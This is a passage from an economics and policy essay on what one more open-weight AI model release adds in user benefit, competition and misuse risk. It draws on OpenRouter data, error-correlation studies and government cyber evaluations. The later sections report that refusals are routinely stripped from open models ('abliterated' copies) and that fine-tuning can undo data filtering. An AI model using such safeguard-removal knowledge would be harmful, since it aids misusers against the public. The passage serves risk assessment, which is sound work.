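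These findings suggest that models with equal scores aren't necessarily substitutes, but they are weak evidence about open releases because all three models were closed. Fradkin also had no control group, and OpenRouter's traffic grew from around 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens (word fragments) a day in those three months, so a rival whose usage stayed flat may have lost customers it would otherwise have gained. Gemini 2.5 Pro was free and had usage limits at the time. The data left out people who use apps like ChatGPT directly, and an unusually large share of the recorded usage was programming and role play.

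Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues' later study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), added company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It followed six releases on OpenRouter, again all closed, and found the same split between models that replaced their own predecessors and models that grew without visibly displacing anything. But total usage rarely rose above its existing trend when a major model came out, which makes it harder to believe that each new model brings in many new users. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from xAI.

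The Azure records also weaken the finding about using several models at once. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms sent over 90% of their work to a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mostly experimenting and hadn't settled on different models for different jobs.

The benefit of variety across tasks looks more solid. No model led in all twelve kinds of use that OpenRouter tracks, such as programming, law and translation. Programmers used models close to the frontier, while people doing translation or role play mostly chose much weaker ones. Models like Muse Glimmer can therefore attract users who don't need anything stronger.

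MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that older models often keep their users, which is surprising because OpenRouter makes swapping so easy. It offers two kinds of explanation: either the models really differ, or switching is harder than it seems, because testing is expensive and people have built their software around one model. If the models really differ, the next open release will suit some users better than anything they have now. If switching is hard, most existing users will ignore the release even when it would suit them better. Usage figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

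### Whether new open models differ from old ones

A more direct way to measure variety is to give many models the same questions and see whether they make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with 349 open models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Every pair of models agreed more often than the random rate. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models including many closed ones, models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

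Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. Two Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If open models become more alike as they improve, σ rises and each new one adds less, regardless of how many are already available.

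How much of this similarity is real depends on how often unrelated models would be expected to agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on the choice of this baseline and on which models and questions are compared. For example, two models may both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones without having anything else in common. Kim and colleagues avoid that problem by looking only at questions both models got wrong, but their random rate still assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely. If one of three wrong answers attracted 70% of the mistakes and the others 15% each, two unrelated models would give the same answer on 53.5% of the questions they both got wrong, close to the 60% on the second leaderboard.

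Tempting wrong answers may also explain part of the link with accuracy, since the questions that strong models still miss are more likely to have a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. But tempting wrong answers can't easily explain why models from the same company agree more than models from different companies.

A study of forecasting has a similar weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests several causes, including overlapping training data and similar training on human feedback. But an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so even independent forecasters would have correlated errors. Some of the models may also have seen the answers in training.

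Multiple-choice questions may not show much about open-ended work. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. For a user who wants fresh ideas, a second model may add less than a second person would.

Companies can also make models more alike through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on text generated by its closed Muse Spark models. The effect on variety depends on whether other open models were trained on the same source. If none were, Muse Glimmer may give people a model they can download that has some of Muse Spark's tendencies. If several companies trained their open models on the same closed one, those models would probably differ less than people would expect of models from different companies.

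### When everyone relies on one model

Variety can help not only people who pick a better model but also people who never choose one. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same system, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop and can lose it to one disease.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that without any such disaster, a group of decision-makers can still make worse decisions overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each would use alone. Suppose two firms hire from the same pool, and an algorithm ranks candidates a little better than either firm's recruiter. Each firm has a reason to use it. But if both do, neither makes an offer to a strong candidate whom the algorithm underrates, though a recruiter at one of the firms might have noticed her.

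Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms all used the same model, they would interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. If the firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% would get none (0.75^20). When each firm used a model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Five or six firms choosing independently would produce roughly the same rate, so the different models gave applicants a good deal of variety, but much less than 20 independent firms would have.

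Not all of that 20% is harm, because some applicants were unsuitable and any competent recruiter would have turned them down. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Peng and Garg, who argue that monoculture can help applicants on average, because firms hire about as many people either way and the applicants they all like get more offers to choose from.

The symmetry argument does not account for the harm from monoculture. An employer might gain nothing by switching from one open model to another of equal quality, yet the switch could give a second chance to some applicants the first model rejected. That benefit depends on people using the new model and on its making different mistakes. A release can even reduce the variety of models in use, if the new model is slightly better than the rest and everyone switches to it.

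Some evidence suggests that use is concentrated. In the 2024 Hugging Face download figures that Miller and colleagues collected, the most downloaded language model was GPT-2, which was five years old. The highest-ranked Llama 3 model was 55th. They also counted papers that named any of eight families of open models in the title or abstract and had at least two citations. Of about 2,400 mentions, GPT-2 had 49% and Llama 2 had 22%. However, older models have had longer to collect papers, and a paper can name a model without using it. Downloads also don't show what people do with the files. Because these figures predate nearly all the open models discussed here, they are weak evidence of how use is spread across models in late 2026.

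### What a second model adds to research

Research is the use of open models documented in the most detail. Miller and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned well-known open models. They found 258 that needed access to the weights, or 242 without duplicates. Of these, 67% fine-tuned a model, 27% examined its internals, 27% compressed it, 16% made other modifications, 8% trained it further on large amounts of general text, 8% combined it with other models and 1% used it to test hardware. In a separate sample of 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send prompts and study the answers.

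This comparison of open models with closed ones shows the benefit of having any open model, but not of adding another. Miller and colleagues write that researchers may learn more from fine-tuning when there are more and better open models. They support this with examples but did not measure how much researchers learned from one model compared with several.

The examples suggest that how much variety adds depends on the research. Combining models requires at least two different ones. One team merged a general-purpose model with one specialised in biology, and after some fine-tuning the result did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical benchmarks. A second general-purpose model with the same strengths would have been less useful.

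Having several open models helps with fine-tuning because it's hard to know in advance which one will respond best to new data. Researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on a chemistry dataset they had built, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Each additional model is like another draw in the logit model, so it raises the expected best result, but by less each time, as with ordinary users.

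A second model also helps researchers check that a finding isn't a quirk of the first. One team trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that they couldn't infer that B is A. The result held for both GPT-3, which is closed, and Meta's open Llama 1. Finding the problem in models from two companies is much stronger evidence of a general weakness than finding it in one model. But if models share most of their training data and make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest, a second model is weaker confirmation than it seems, and a tenth adds very little.

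Researchers sometimes gain more from sharing a model than from having many. In 2021 a Stanford team used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, an alternative to ordinary fine-tuning that uses fewer resources, and other papers have cited it more than 4,000 times. A year later another team modified GPT-2 to show a faster way for models to process long texts, and at least seven other papers in the sample went on to use the method. Neither team needed the most capable model available. Researchers who test their methods on the same model can compare results directly, which gets harder as they spread out over more models.

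Miller and colleagues' sample is biased toward popular models with high test scores, and the newest came out in April 2024. None of the eight families has published its training data, so the study could not capture research that depends on it. Models like BLOOM and OLMo, which come with their data, let researchers study how particular texts cause a model's biases and weaknesses. Few open models publish their training data, so a mediocre model that does may add more to such research than another high-scoring model that doesn't.

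## What another open model adds to competition

An open model can also benefit people who never use it. A bank that pays for a closed service gains if the developer cuts its price to keep customers from leaving for an open model. A small company that rents an open model gains when more hosts offer it. A start-up that trains its own model may save months of work by copying a method that an earlier developer published. The logit model leaves out these gains because it counts only users whom a new model suits better than the old ones.

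### Pressure on closed prices

Suppose a closed model costs $2.00 per million tokens, and an open model appears that does the same work for $0.20. The closed developer has a reason to charge less or to offer something the open model lacks. A second open model at $0.20 adds little pressure, because customers already had that option. It adds some if it suits customers who rejected the first, such as a company that refuses to use Chinese models. Otherwise, most of the effect on closed prices comes from the first open model at each level of capability.

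There is little direct evidence that closed developers respond to open models by cutting prices. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models on OpenRouter mostly kept their launch price. Weighted by usage, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open models. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the newer model was more capable, so competition may affect quality more than price.

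The price of a given level of ability has fallen sharply, by about a thousandfold in two years for models as good as GPT-4. In the 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version of their study, as quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, Demirer and colleagues give three causes: better model designs and training, more efficient hardware and serving, and competition. Open models are only one source of that competition, alongside rivalry among closed developers.

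In the December 2025 working paper, Demirer and colleagues also compared the prices of 152 models with similar scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Open models were 85% to 91% cheaper, depending on what else the comparison held constant. This is a saving over closed models, and a new open model doesn't add to it if equally cheap open ones already exist. A gap that large also suggests that open models put only weak pressure on closed prices. If customers saw open models as good replacements, a closed developer charging ten times as much would lose most of its business.

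Closed developers kept most of the usage and revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in 2025. Demirer and colleagues write that open models' share of tokens there stayed below 30%, but their weekly figures show it rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August and falling back to 25% in December. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, used data from the same marketplace and found an average of 21% between May and September, so the August peak may depend on how researchers count. Open models took only about 4% of the revenue.

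Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers could have saved by switching. For each closed model in use each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. If they found one, they moved all of the closed model's usage to it and recalculated the bill. They repeated this with four benchmarks, choosing among multiple candidates by the highest score, the lowest price or the best ratio of the two. Spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%, and average benchmark scores would have risen by about 14%.

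They multiplied the 70.6% saving rate by $35.1 billion, an estimate of companies' total spending on this kind of access in 2025, to get unrealised savings of $24.8 billion a year. Other estimates of the saving rate and the market's size give between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

These figures probably overstate what customers could save. OpenRouter handles about 1% of the market or less, and its customers may not be typical. Benchmarks miss things companies pay for, such as reliability and someone to hold responsible for failures, and a company that has spent months tuning its prompts to one model must pay to redo that work for another. Nagle and Yue also acknowledge that customers could get some of the savings by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. And the calculation assumes that hosts could take on the extra work without raising their prices.

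Even if the $24.8 billion estimate were exact, it would be a poor guide to the benefit of the next release. The simulation uses the best open model already available, so adding another with the same score and price would not change the estimate. For example, OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million tokens, while the open Qwen 3 235B cost $0.18 and beat it on two benchmarks. Switching would save a customer $1.82 per million tokens. A new open model that matched Qwen at $0.15 would save three cents more, which is unlikely to persuade a customer who did not switch to save $1.82.

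A new open model could help more by removing whatever keeps customers from switching. Nagle and Yue suggest that some companies distrust unfamiliar brands or wrongly believe that a Chinese model running on an American host sends their data to China. OpenAI's gpt-oss should have reassured such customers, yet Nagle and Yue list gpt-oss-120b among the open models that beat popular closed ones on both score and price without attracting their users. However, their data cover only the model's first few weeks.

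Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 to 23% in one week of July. The other 77% includes closed models from other companies, so the open share was smaller than that. The four companies' closed models still processed almost three times as many tokens in July as in January. Losing share in a fast-growing market gives them less reason to cut prices than losing customers would.

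### Hosts that sell the same model

Anyone with enough graphics cards can download an open model and sell access to it. In 2025 OpenRouter's customers could choose among 16 hosts for DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosting companies on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025.

Hosts that sell the same weights can undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of running the model. Another model with similar quality and running costs then can't lower the price much. If a million tokens cost 20 cents to produce and sell for 22, more competition can save customers at most two cents. A new model that needs half the computing could save them about 11 cents, and one that does better work at the same cost gives them more for their money. As similar models accumulate, later releases therefore give customers better value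 mainly by being cheaper to run or more capable.

Newer models aren't always cheaper to run. Taboga reports that running Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' full set of tests cost $2,437, compared with $712 for the older GLM-5.2.

Low prices and large numbers of hosts suggest that open models sell near cost, but neither Nagle and Yue nor Demirer and colleagues could see what hosts pay to run them. Nagle and Yue found that open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation in log price. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts charge widely different prices for the same model. Faster hosts tend to charge more, but the price differences were still larger than Demirer and colleagues expected.

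Demirer and colleagues also estimated how customers respond when one host of an open model becomes cheaper than another. A 1% lower price went with about 1.1% more tokens, a price elasticity of 1.11. This seems too small for a market where identical products compete. The standard formula for the most profitable price is:

price = cost × elasticity / (elasticity − 1)

With an elasticity of 1.11, a host would maximize its profit by charging about ten times its cost. Sixteen competing hosts are unlikely to all be able to do that, so the estimate probably captures customers' day-to-day reactions and misses those who switch over several months. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so some of the measured response doesn't come from customers' decisions.

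Many open models attract little competition among hosts. In late 2025, 137 open models on OpenRouter had one host, 32 had two and 14 had ten or more. A late release that closely resembles popular models may get one host or none. The developer's licence can also limit competition, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose largest hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

### More developers

In 2025, the number of models that had appeared on OpenRouter grew from 253 to 651, and the number of developers grew from 43 to 85. By December, 75 of the developers made open models and 10 made closed ones. The number of closed developers hadn't changed since April.

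Customers also switched models quickly. The ten most used models in December 2025 had about 60% of all usage, up from about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. These figures cover closed models as well as open ones, so they show that a good new model can win customers quickly, but not that open developers caused the switching.

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and N equal companies score 10,000/N. Going from one company to two lowers the index by 5,000 points, but going from 20 to 21 lowers it by only 24. If competition depended only on the number of equal companies, late entrants would add almost nothing to it.

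In practice, the competitors are far from equal. When Demirer and colleagues calculated the index for each kind of use, programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, about the same as two or three equal companies, and translation scored nearly 8,000. Hundreds of models were available, but people doing one kind of work mostly used a few of them. Another model of about the same quality is unlikely to change that unless customers notice it, but a clearly better one can, because a newcomer could win many users in a market with few popular models.

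### Methods that later developers reuse

Developers that publish their models often explain how they trained them. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it reported costs far below those of comparable models. According to Taboga, the reinforcement-learning stage cost about $294,000 in computing, and the estimate for the base model was $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and failed experiments. Stanford's AI Index put the computing cost of Llama 3.1 405B at about $170 million. DeepSeek's figures mostly came from the company itself, and later analyses questioned them. But if even part of the saving was real, other developers could copy the methods.

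The benefit of a published training method differs from that of a price cut because any number of developers can use the same method. If a method saves $5 million on each training run, and eight other developers each do one suitable run a year, together they save $40 million a year. But if one of the eight would otherwise have found and published the method after an average of three months, the first developer's publication accounts for only about $10 million of those savings.

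With 16 developers instead of eight, the method saves $80 million a year. But with twice as many companies working on the problem, someone else would publish it in about six weeks, so the benefit is still about $10 million. Under these assumptions, a new method is worth the same however many open developers there are. It is worth more if the idea is unusual enough that nobody else would have found it soon, and nothing if someone has already published it. A near-equal model trained with familiar methods therefore adds little, even if the whole field learned something from an earlier model with the same score.

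The benefit also depends less on the weights than it seems to, since a company can publish its method in a paper and keep the model closed. Releasing the weights lets others check that the method works and gives them a model to learn from that the developer can't take away or limit. Closed developers often hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which Taboga considers the most useful part for training another model, while R1 showed its reasoning in full. Developers who already have a strong open model to learn from gain much less from another at the same level.

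Nobody has measured how much these spillovers are worth. Nagle and Yue leave them out of their estimates and say the spillovers may be larger than the savings they measured.

### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices offer a rough way to compare an early open release with a later one. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, measured the change in closing prices over 24–27 January 2025 for DeepSeek R1's release and over 15–17 July 2026 for Kimi K3's.

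| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology companies) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM | no figure | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. According to Taboga, R1 changed investors' view of how much computing AI needs. If companies could train and run a strong model so cheaply, they might buy fewer chips. K3 was priced much closer to the leading closed models, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so investors learned little from it about costs. They did learn that there was another strong supplier, which was bad news for companies like Zhipu and MiniMax that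 depended heavily on selling similar models. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open models, but they have other large businesses and didn't suffer comparable losses.

This suggests that a later open release can still change expectations greatly. But the comparison is weak evidence about whether the effect fades. Both periods fell in earnings seasons, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga doesn't try to separate these effects from those of the releases. He has no prices for Zhipu and MiniMax in January 2025, so he can't show whether R1 hurt their prospects as much as K3 did. K3 was also ahead of every earlier open model, so it is a poor test of the effect of a near-equal release. Moonshot had also announced K3's weights but not yet published them.

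A fall in share prices doesn't measure a benefit. Zhipu's investors may have expected its customers to pay less, which would be a gain for the customers, or expected Moonshot to earn the money instead.

Demand for AI kept growing after R1 despite the fall in Nvidia's shares. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga concludes that open models move profits from one part of the industry to another without eliminating them. He compares this with the 1990s, when free software such as Linux took business from some vendors but lowered costs for companies selling services built on it.

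### When companies have less reason to publish

A developer that publishes its model may be helping its future competitors. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model this problem mathematically in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. In the first of two periods, an established developer sets a licence fee and decides how much of its AI model to publish, and an app company adapts that model for its users. In the second, a newcomer offers a rival model and the app company decides whether to switch.

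Openness makes the established developer's model cheaper to adapt in the first period. It also makes the newcomer's model cheaper to adapt in the second, because the app company can reuse published tools and settings. However, the app company learns from working with the first model, which makes it cheaper to stay with that model.

The established developer's best choice depends on how much the app company learns. If the company learns little, keeping it as a customer costs too much, so the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the company leave later. If the company learns more, the developer keeps the high fee but publishes less to make leaving harder. If the company learns a lot, the developer charges a low fee to encourage use and publishes more again, though not everything.

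A law requiring full openness can therefore backfire. A developer that would have charged the app company a low fee to keep its business can no longer expect to keep it, so it raises the fee in the first period. The app company then adapts the model less, and this loss can outweigh the gain from easier switching in the second period. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. The trap can disappear if the app company's experience also helps it use other models. A small subsidy for using models can also backfire, because in some cases the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy and publishes less.

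The theory shows how a release can help a future rival's customers. But it includes only one established developer and one newcomer, so it doesn't show whether the tenth open release helps the next entrant as much as the first did. The tenth probably helps less, since the app company can already reuse what nine other developers have published. For the same reason, the tenth developer has less to lose by publishing.

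Crowding can also make open models harder to fund. Suppose open developers together earn $600 million a year from hosting and support, after running costs, and share it equally. If each spends $100 million a year on training, six developers break even. A seventh would cut each share to about $86 million, and all seven would lose money. Some might spend less on training, stop publishing their weights or leave the market. If one of the original six leaves, customers still have six open models, and the seventh release has added little or nothing. The marginal benefit is negative if the company that leaves would have made better models than the one that replaced it.

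This example assumes that open developers have to earn their income from their models. Alibaba can keep publishing Qwen models at a loss if they bring customers to its cloud service. For a newcomer without customers, a crowded market may even be a reason to publish, because few people would pay for an unknown closed model when they can download good ones for free.

Companies' release decisions are hard to trace to crowding among open models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, kept those of Muse Spark closed in April 2026, and released the smaller Muse Glimmer openly in August. Meta may have kept its strongest model closed because open rivals had made publishing less rewarding, or it may simply have wanted to sell access to it.

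### Adoption and net gain

The number of people who adopt a new model can greatly overstate its benefit, which is how much better off they are than they would have been without it.

Suppose a new open model attracts a million users. Of these, 900,000 switch from a nearly equal open model and gain $1 a month each, 60,000 switch from an expensive closed service and gain $15, and 40,000 had not used AI before and gain $10. The total gain is $2.2 million a month. An analyst who valued every user at $15 would estimate it at $15 million. Users who switched from the nearly equal model make up 90% of adoption but only 41% of the total gain.

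Usage data show that this kind of switching is common. Besides the move from the previous Claude to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of Azure customers using the two most popular older models dropped steeply when GPT-4o came out. Both new models were closed and improved on earlier ones, so people who switched probably gained something. If a new model is only about as good as the old one, a similar amount of switching may bring almost no benefit.

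Growth in a model's use is not all net gain, even when users don't visibly switch from other models. Grok Code Fast 1 brought in a lot of new use in 2025, but xAI had subsidised it, and users of the coding tool Roo Code got it for free, so part of their benefit was money that xAI gave up.

When competition from an open model lowers prices, much of what customers gain can be money that sellers lose. Suppose customers buy 100 trillion tokens a month at $2.00 per million, and competition cuts the price to $1.50. If use rises to 110 trillion tokens, customers gain $52.5 million a month, but $50 million of that is revenue the seller loses on tokens it was already selling. If each extra million tokens costs $0.50 to produce, the seller earns $10 million on the new sales. Adding the customers' remaining $2.5 million gives a combined gain of $12.5 million. The $50 million transfer still matters to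 someone who wants AI to be cheaper for schools or poorer countries, but it isn't part of the combined gain.

It is uncertain how much lower prices increase use. Demirer and colleagues argue that total demand responds less to price than demand for a single host, so in the short run a market-wide price cut probably raises use by a smaller percentage than it lowers the price. The effect could be much larger over several years, as companies find new uses for cheap models. Taboga notes that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026, but the models also improved greatly in that time.

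Nagle and Yue also simulated the reverse switch, moving users of open models to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. This gives a rough estimate of the net gain from all existing open models. Users' bills would have risen by only 1.0% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's total revenue, or about $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion a year across the whole market. The increase is small partly because open models had a small share of use, and partly because many already had a cheap closed equivalent, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

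This estimate leaves out the value of fine-tuning and people who run open models on their own machines. It also assumes that closed prices would stay the same if open models disappeared, so it misses any pressure that open models put on those prices. The true benefit of having open models is therefore probably higher. But the estimate covers all open models together. If only one disappeared, its users would lose less, because they could move to another open model or to a closed one, whichever was cheaper.

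## Whether the risks of open models level off

People who defend further open releases often argue that the risks level off because misusers need only one good model, while everyone else keeps gaining from having more models to choose from.

To state it exactly, let u be how useful an open model is for one kind of harm, such as breaking into company networks. According to the claim, the harm depends only on the highest u in the open baseline:

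H(O) = h(highest u in O)

If the most useful open model scores 60, a new model that scores 60 or below has zero marginal risk because it doesn't raise the highest score. A new model that scores 70 raises the harm from h(60) to h(70), no matter how many models already score 60.

Defenders of open release usually contrast this with benefits, which they add up over many different users. But each of those users also picks whichever model suits a job best, and there are many misusers too. Written out in full, the two quantities have the same form:

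B(O) = sum over users of the benefit from the best model in O for that user

H(O) = sum over misusers of the harm from the best model in O for that misuser

The second line reduces to the simple formula only if all misusers rank the models in the same order. So the saturation claim depends on the factual assumption that misusers want much the same thing from a model, while other users want different things.

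David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, applied the claim to policy on 19 July 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as writing that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He was right to compare models by task, since a model can be useful for one harm and useless for another. But his example was Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had not yet published, and four days later British and American government testers reported that K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking. His argument applies to limits on tasks K3 does well, but not to limits on tasks that only the closed models can do.

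### Misusers differ too

People who misuse models vary in skill, equipment and language, just as other users do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes them by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A criminal group with rented servers and a person working alone on a laptop are unlikely to want the same model.

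The problem is clearest with hardware. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, ran the model on data-centre graphics cards. Someone without such cards can pay a hosting company, but the host may notice the misuse and close the account. A new small model could therefore be the first adequate one for a misuser who insists on working in private, even if much stronger open models have been out for months. Muse Glimmer helped a student with one graphics card for the same reason.

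Misusers' needs probably still vary less than other users' do, because misusers can ignore a model's licence, country of origin and refusals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", the usual word for copies with the refusals removed, finds more than 8,000 models. With that many available, hardly any misusers need another one.

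Risks don't necessarily level off sooner than benefits just because misusers differ less than other users do. Suppose both groups follow the logit model, and variety matters a tenth as much to misusers as to everyone else. The second model then adds 0.69 units for each ordinary user and 0.069 for each misuser, while the twenty-first adds 0.049 and 0.0049. Both gains shrink at the same rate, so their ratio stays at ten to one. If harm is proportional to what misusers gain, the tenth release has the same ratio of benefit to harm as the second.

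For the added risk from each new open model to shrink faster than the added benefit, misusers' gains must have a ceiling that other people's gains lack. If the values misusers place on models are spread evenly between a floor and a ceiling, while ordinary users still follow the logit model, the ratio of added benefit to added harm is about five times as high for the twenty-first open model as for the second. A ceiling is plausible for a fraudster who wants fluent letters in one language, because a letter that already fools people can't improve much. It is less plausible for someone trying to break into well-defended computers, because a slightly different model might find a way in that others missed.

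### Equal scores, unequal hazards

Even if every misuser agreed about which open model was best, a developer could not read u off a general benchmark. CAISI's report has results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an older open model:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.4% |
| Olympiad-style science problems | 74.5% | 73.5% |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 75.3% | 73.6% |
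| Rewriting tools in another programming language | 41.7% | 43.8% |
| Hacking exercises | 39.3% | about 32% |

The models score within about two points of each other on the four general tests, which is less than the margin of error on most of those tests. They are seven points apart on hacking, but that gap is uncertain because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the exercises.

British results support the same conclusion. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks would suit a data analyst with no security training, and the hardest usually need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, while DeepSeek V4 Pro only matched the older Opus 4.5.

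AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4 Pro fell behind Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

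A developer who judged GLM-5.2 comparable to DeepSeek V4 Pro based on its science and coding scores would have missed the additional help it could give hackers.

Models can also differ because of what their developers leave out of the training data. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, several teams have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological hazards by filtering training data. One method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. However, OpenAI found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think it works best when developers remove material on a whole field of science, and less well for narrow topics.

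Suppose five open models have the same general score and all their developers filtered out hazardous biology. If a sixth developer releases a model with the same score and no filtering, most people have little use for it because they already have five like it, but it is the first of these models to offer the missing biology to someone who wants it. Conversely, once a strong unfiltered model is out, an equally strong filtered one can bring new benefits with almost no added biological risk.

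One reply is that people who want to misuse a filtered model can train the missing knowledge back into it. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and say that the realistic aim is to make this expensive. The reply therefore applies to a well-funded group that has the data, but most people who would like to misuse a model lack both the money and the data.

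Differences in refusals matter less than differences in knowledge, at least among open models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. That test scored how willing and detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack on a known software flaw.

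According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. The difference in refusals matters a great deal when comparing open models with closed ones, but little when comparing two open models, because a misuser can strip the refusals from either.

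### What cheaper models change

Two models can be similarly good at a harmful task and still differ in how often a misuser can afford to use them. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security tested how well seven models could find security flaws that it had planted in practice web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw, and GLM-5.3 found 86%, at $10.49.

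By A Security's figures, someone with $1,000 could find about 95 flaws using GLM-5.3 and more than 1,200 using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That makes releasing DeepSeek's model look much more dangerous than its ability suggests, even if GLM-5.3 is already out. The true difference may be smaller. A Security sells security testing, its figures leave out several parts of a full scan, and it priced GLM-5.3 at the official rate but the other models at what it had paid.

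The harm a cheaper model adds depends on the misuser's other costs. If a fraud costs criminals $50 per victim, including $2 for the model, a model at a tenth of the price lowers the total to $48.20, a saving of less than 4%. If bulk spam costs $2.50 per thousand messages, including $2 for the model, the same price cut lowers the total to 70 cents, a saving of 72%. Another tenfold cut would save only 18 cents more. So the risk levels off even for harms that depend heavily on cost, but later than the simple formula implies.

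Some harms don't require frontier capabilities. Casper and colleagues report that modified versions of open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. For this kind of harm, a slightly more capable model probably adds less risk than one that more people can run and modify.

Ordinary users benefit from low prices too, so a cheap release raises both marginal benefit and marginal risk. If anything, lower prices help them more, because many pay for little besides the model.

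### The next level of capability

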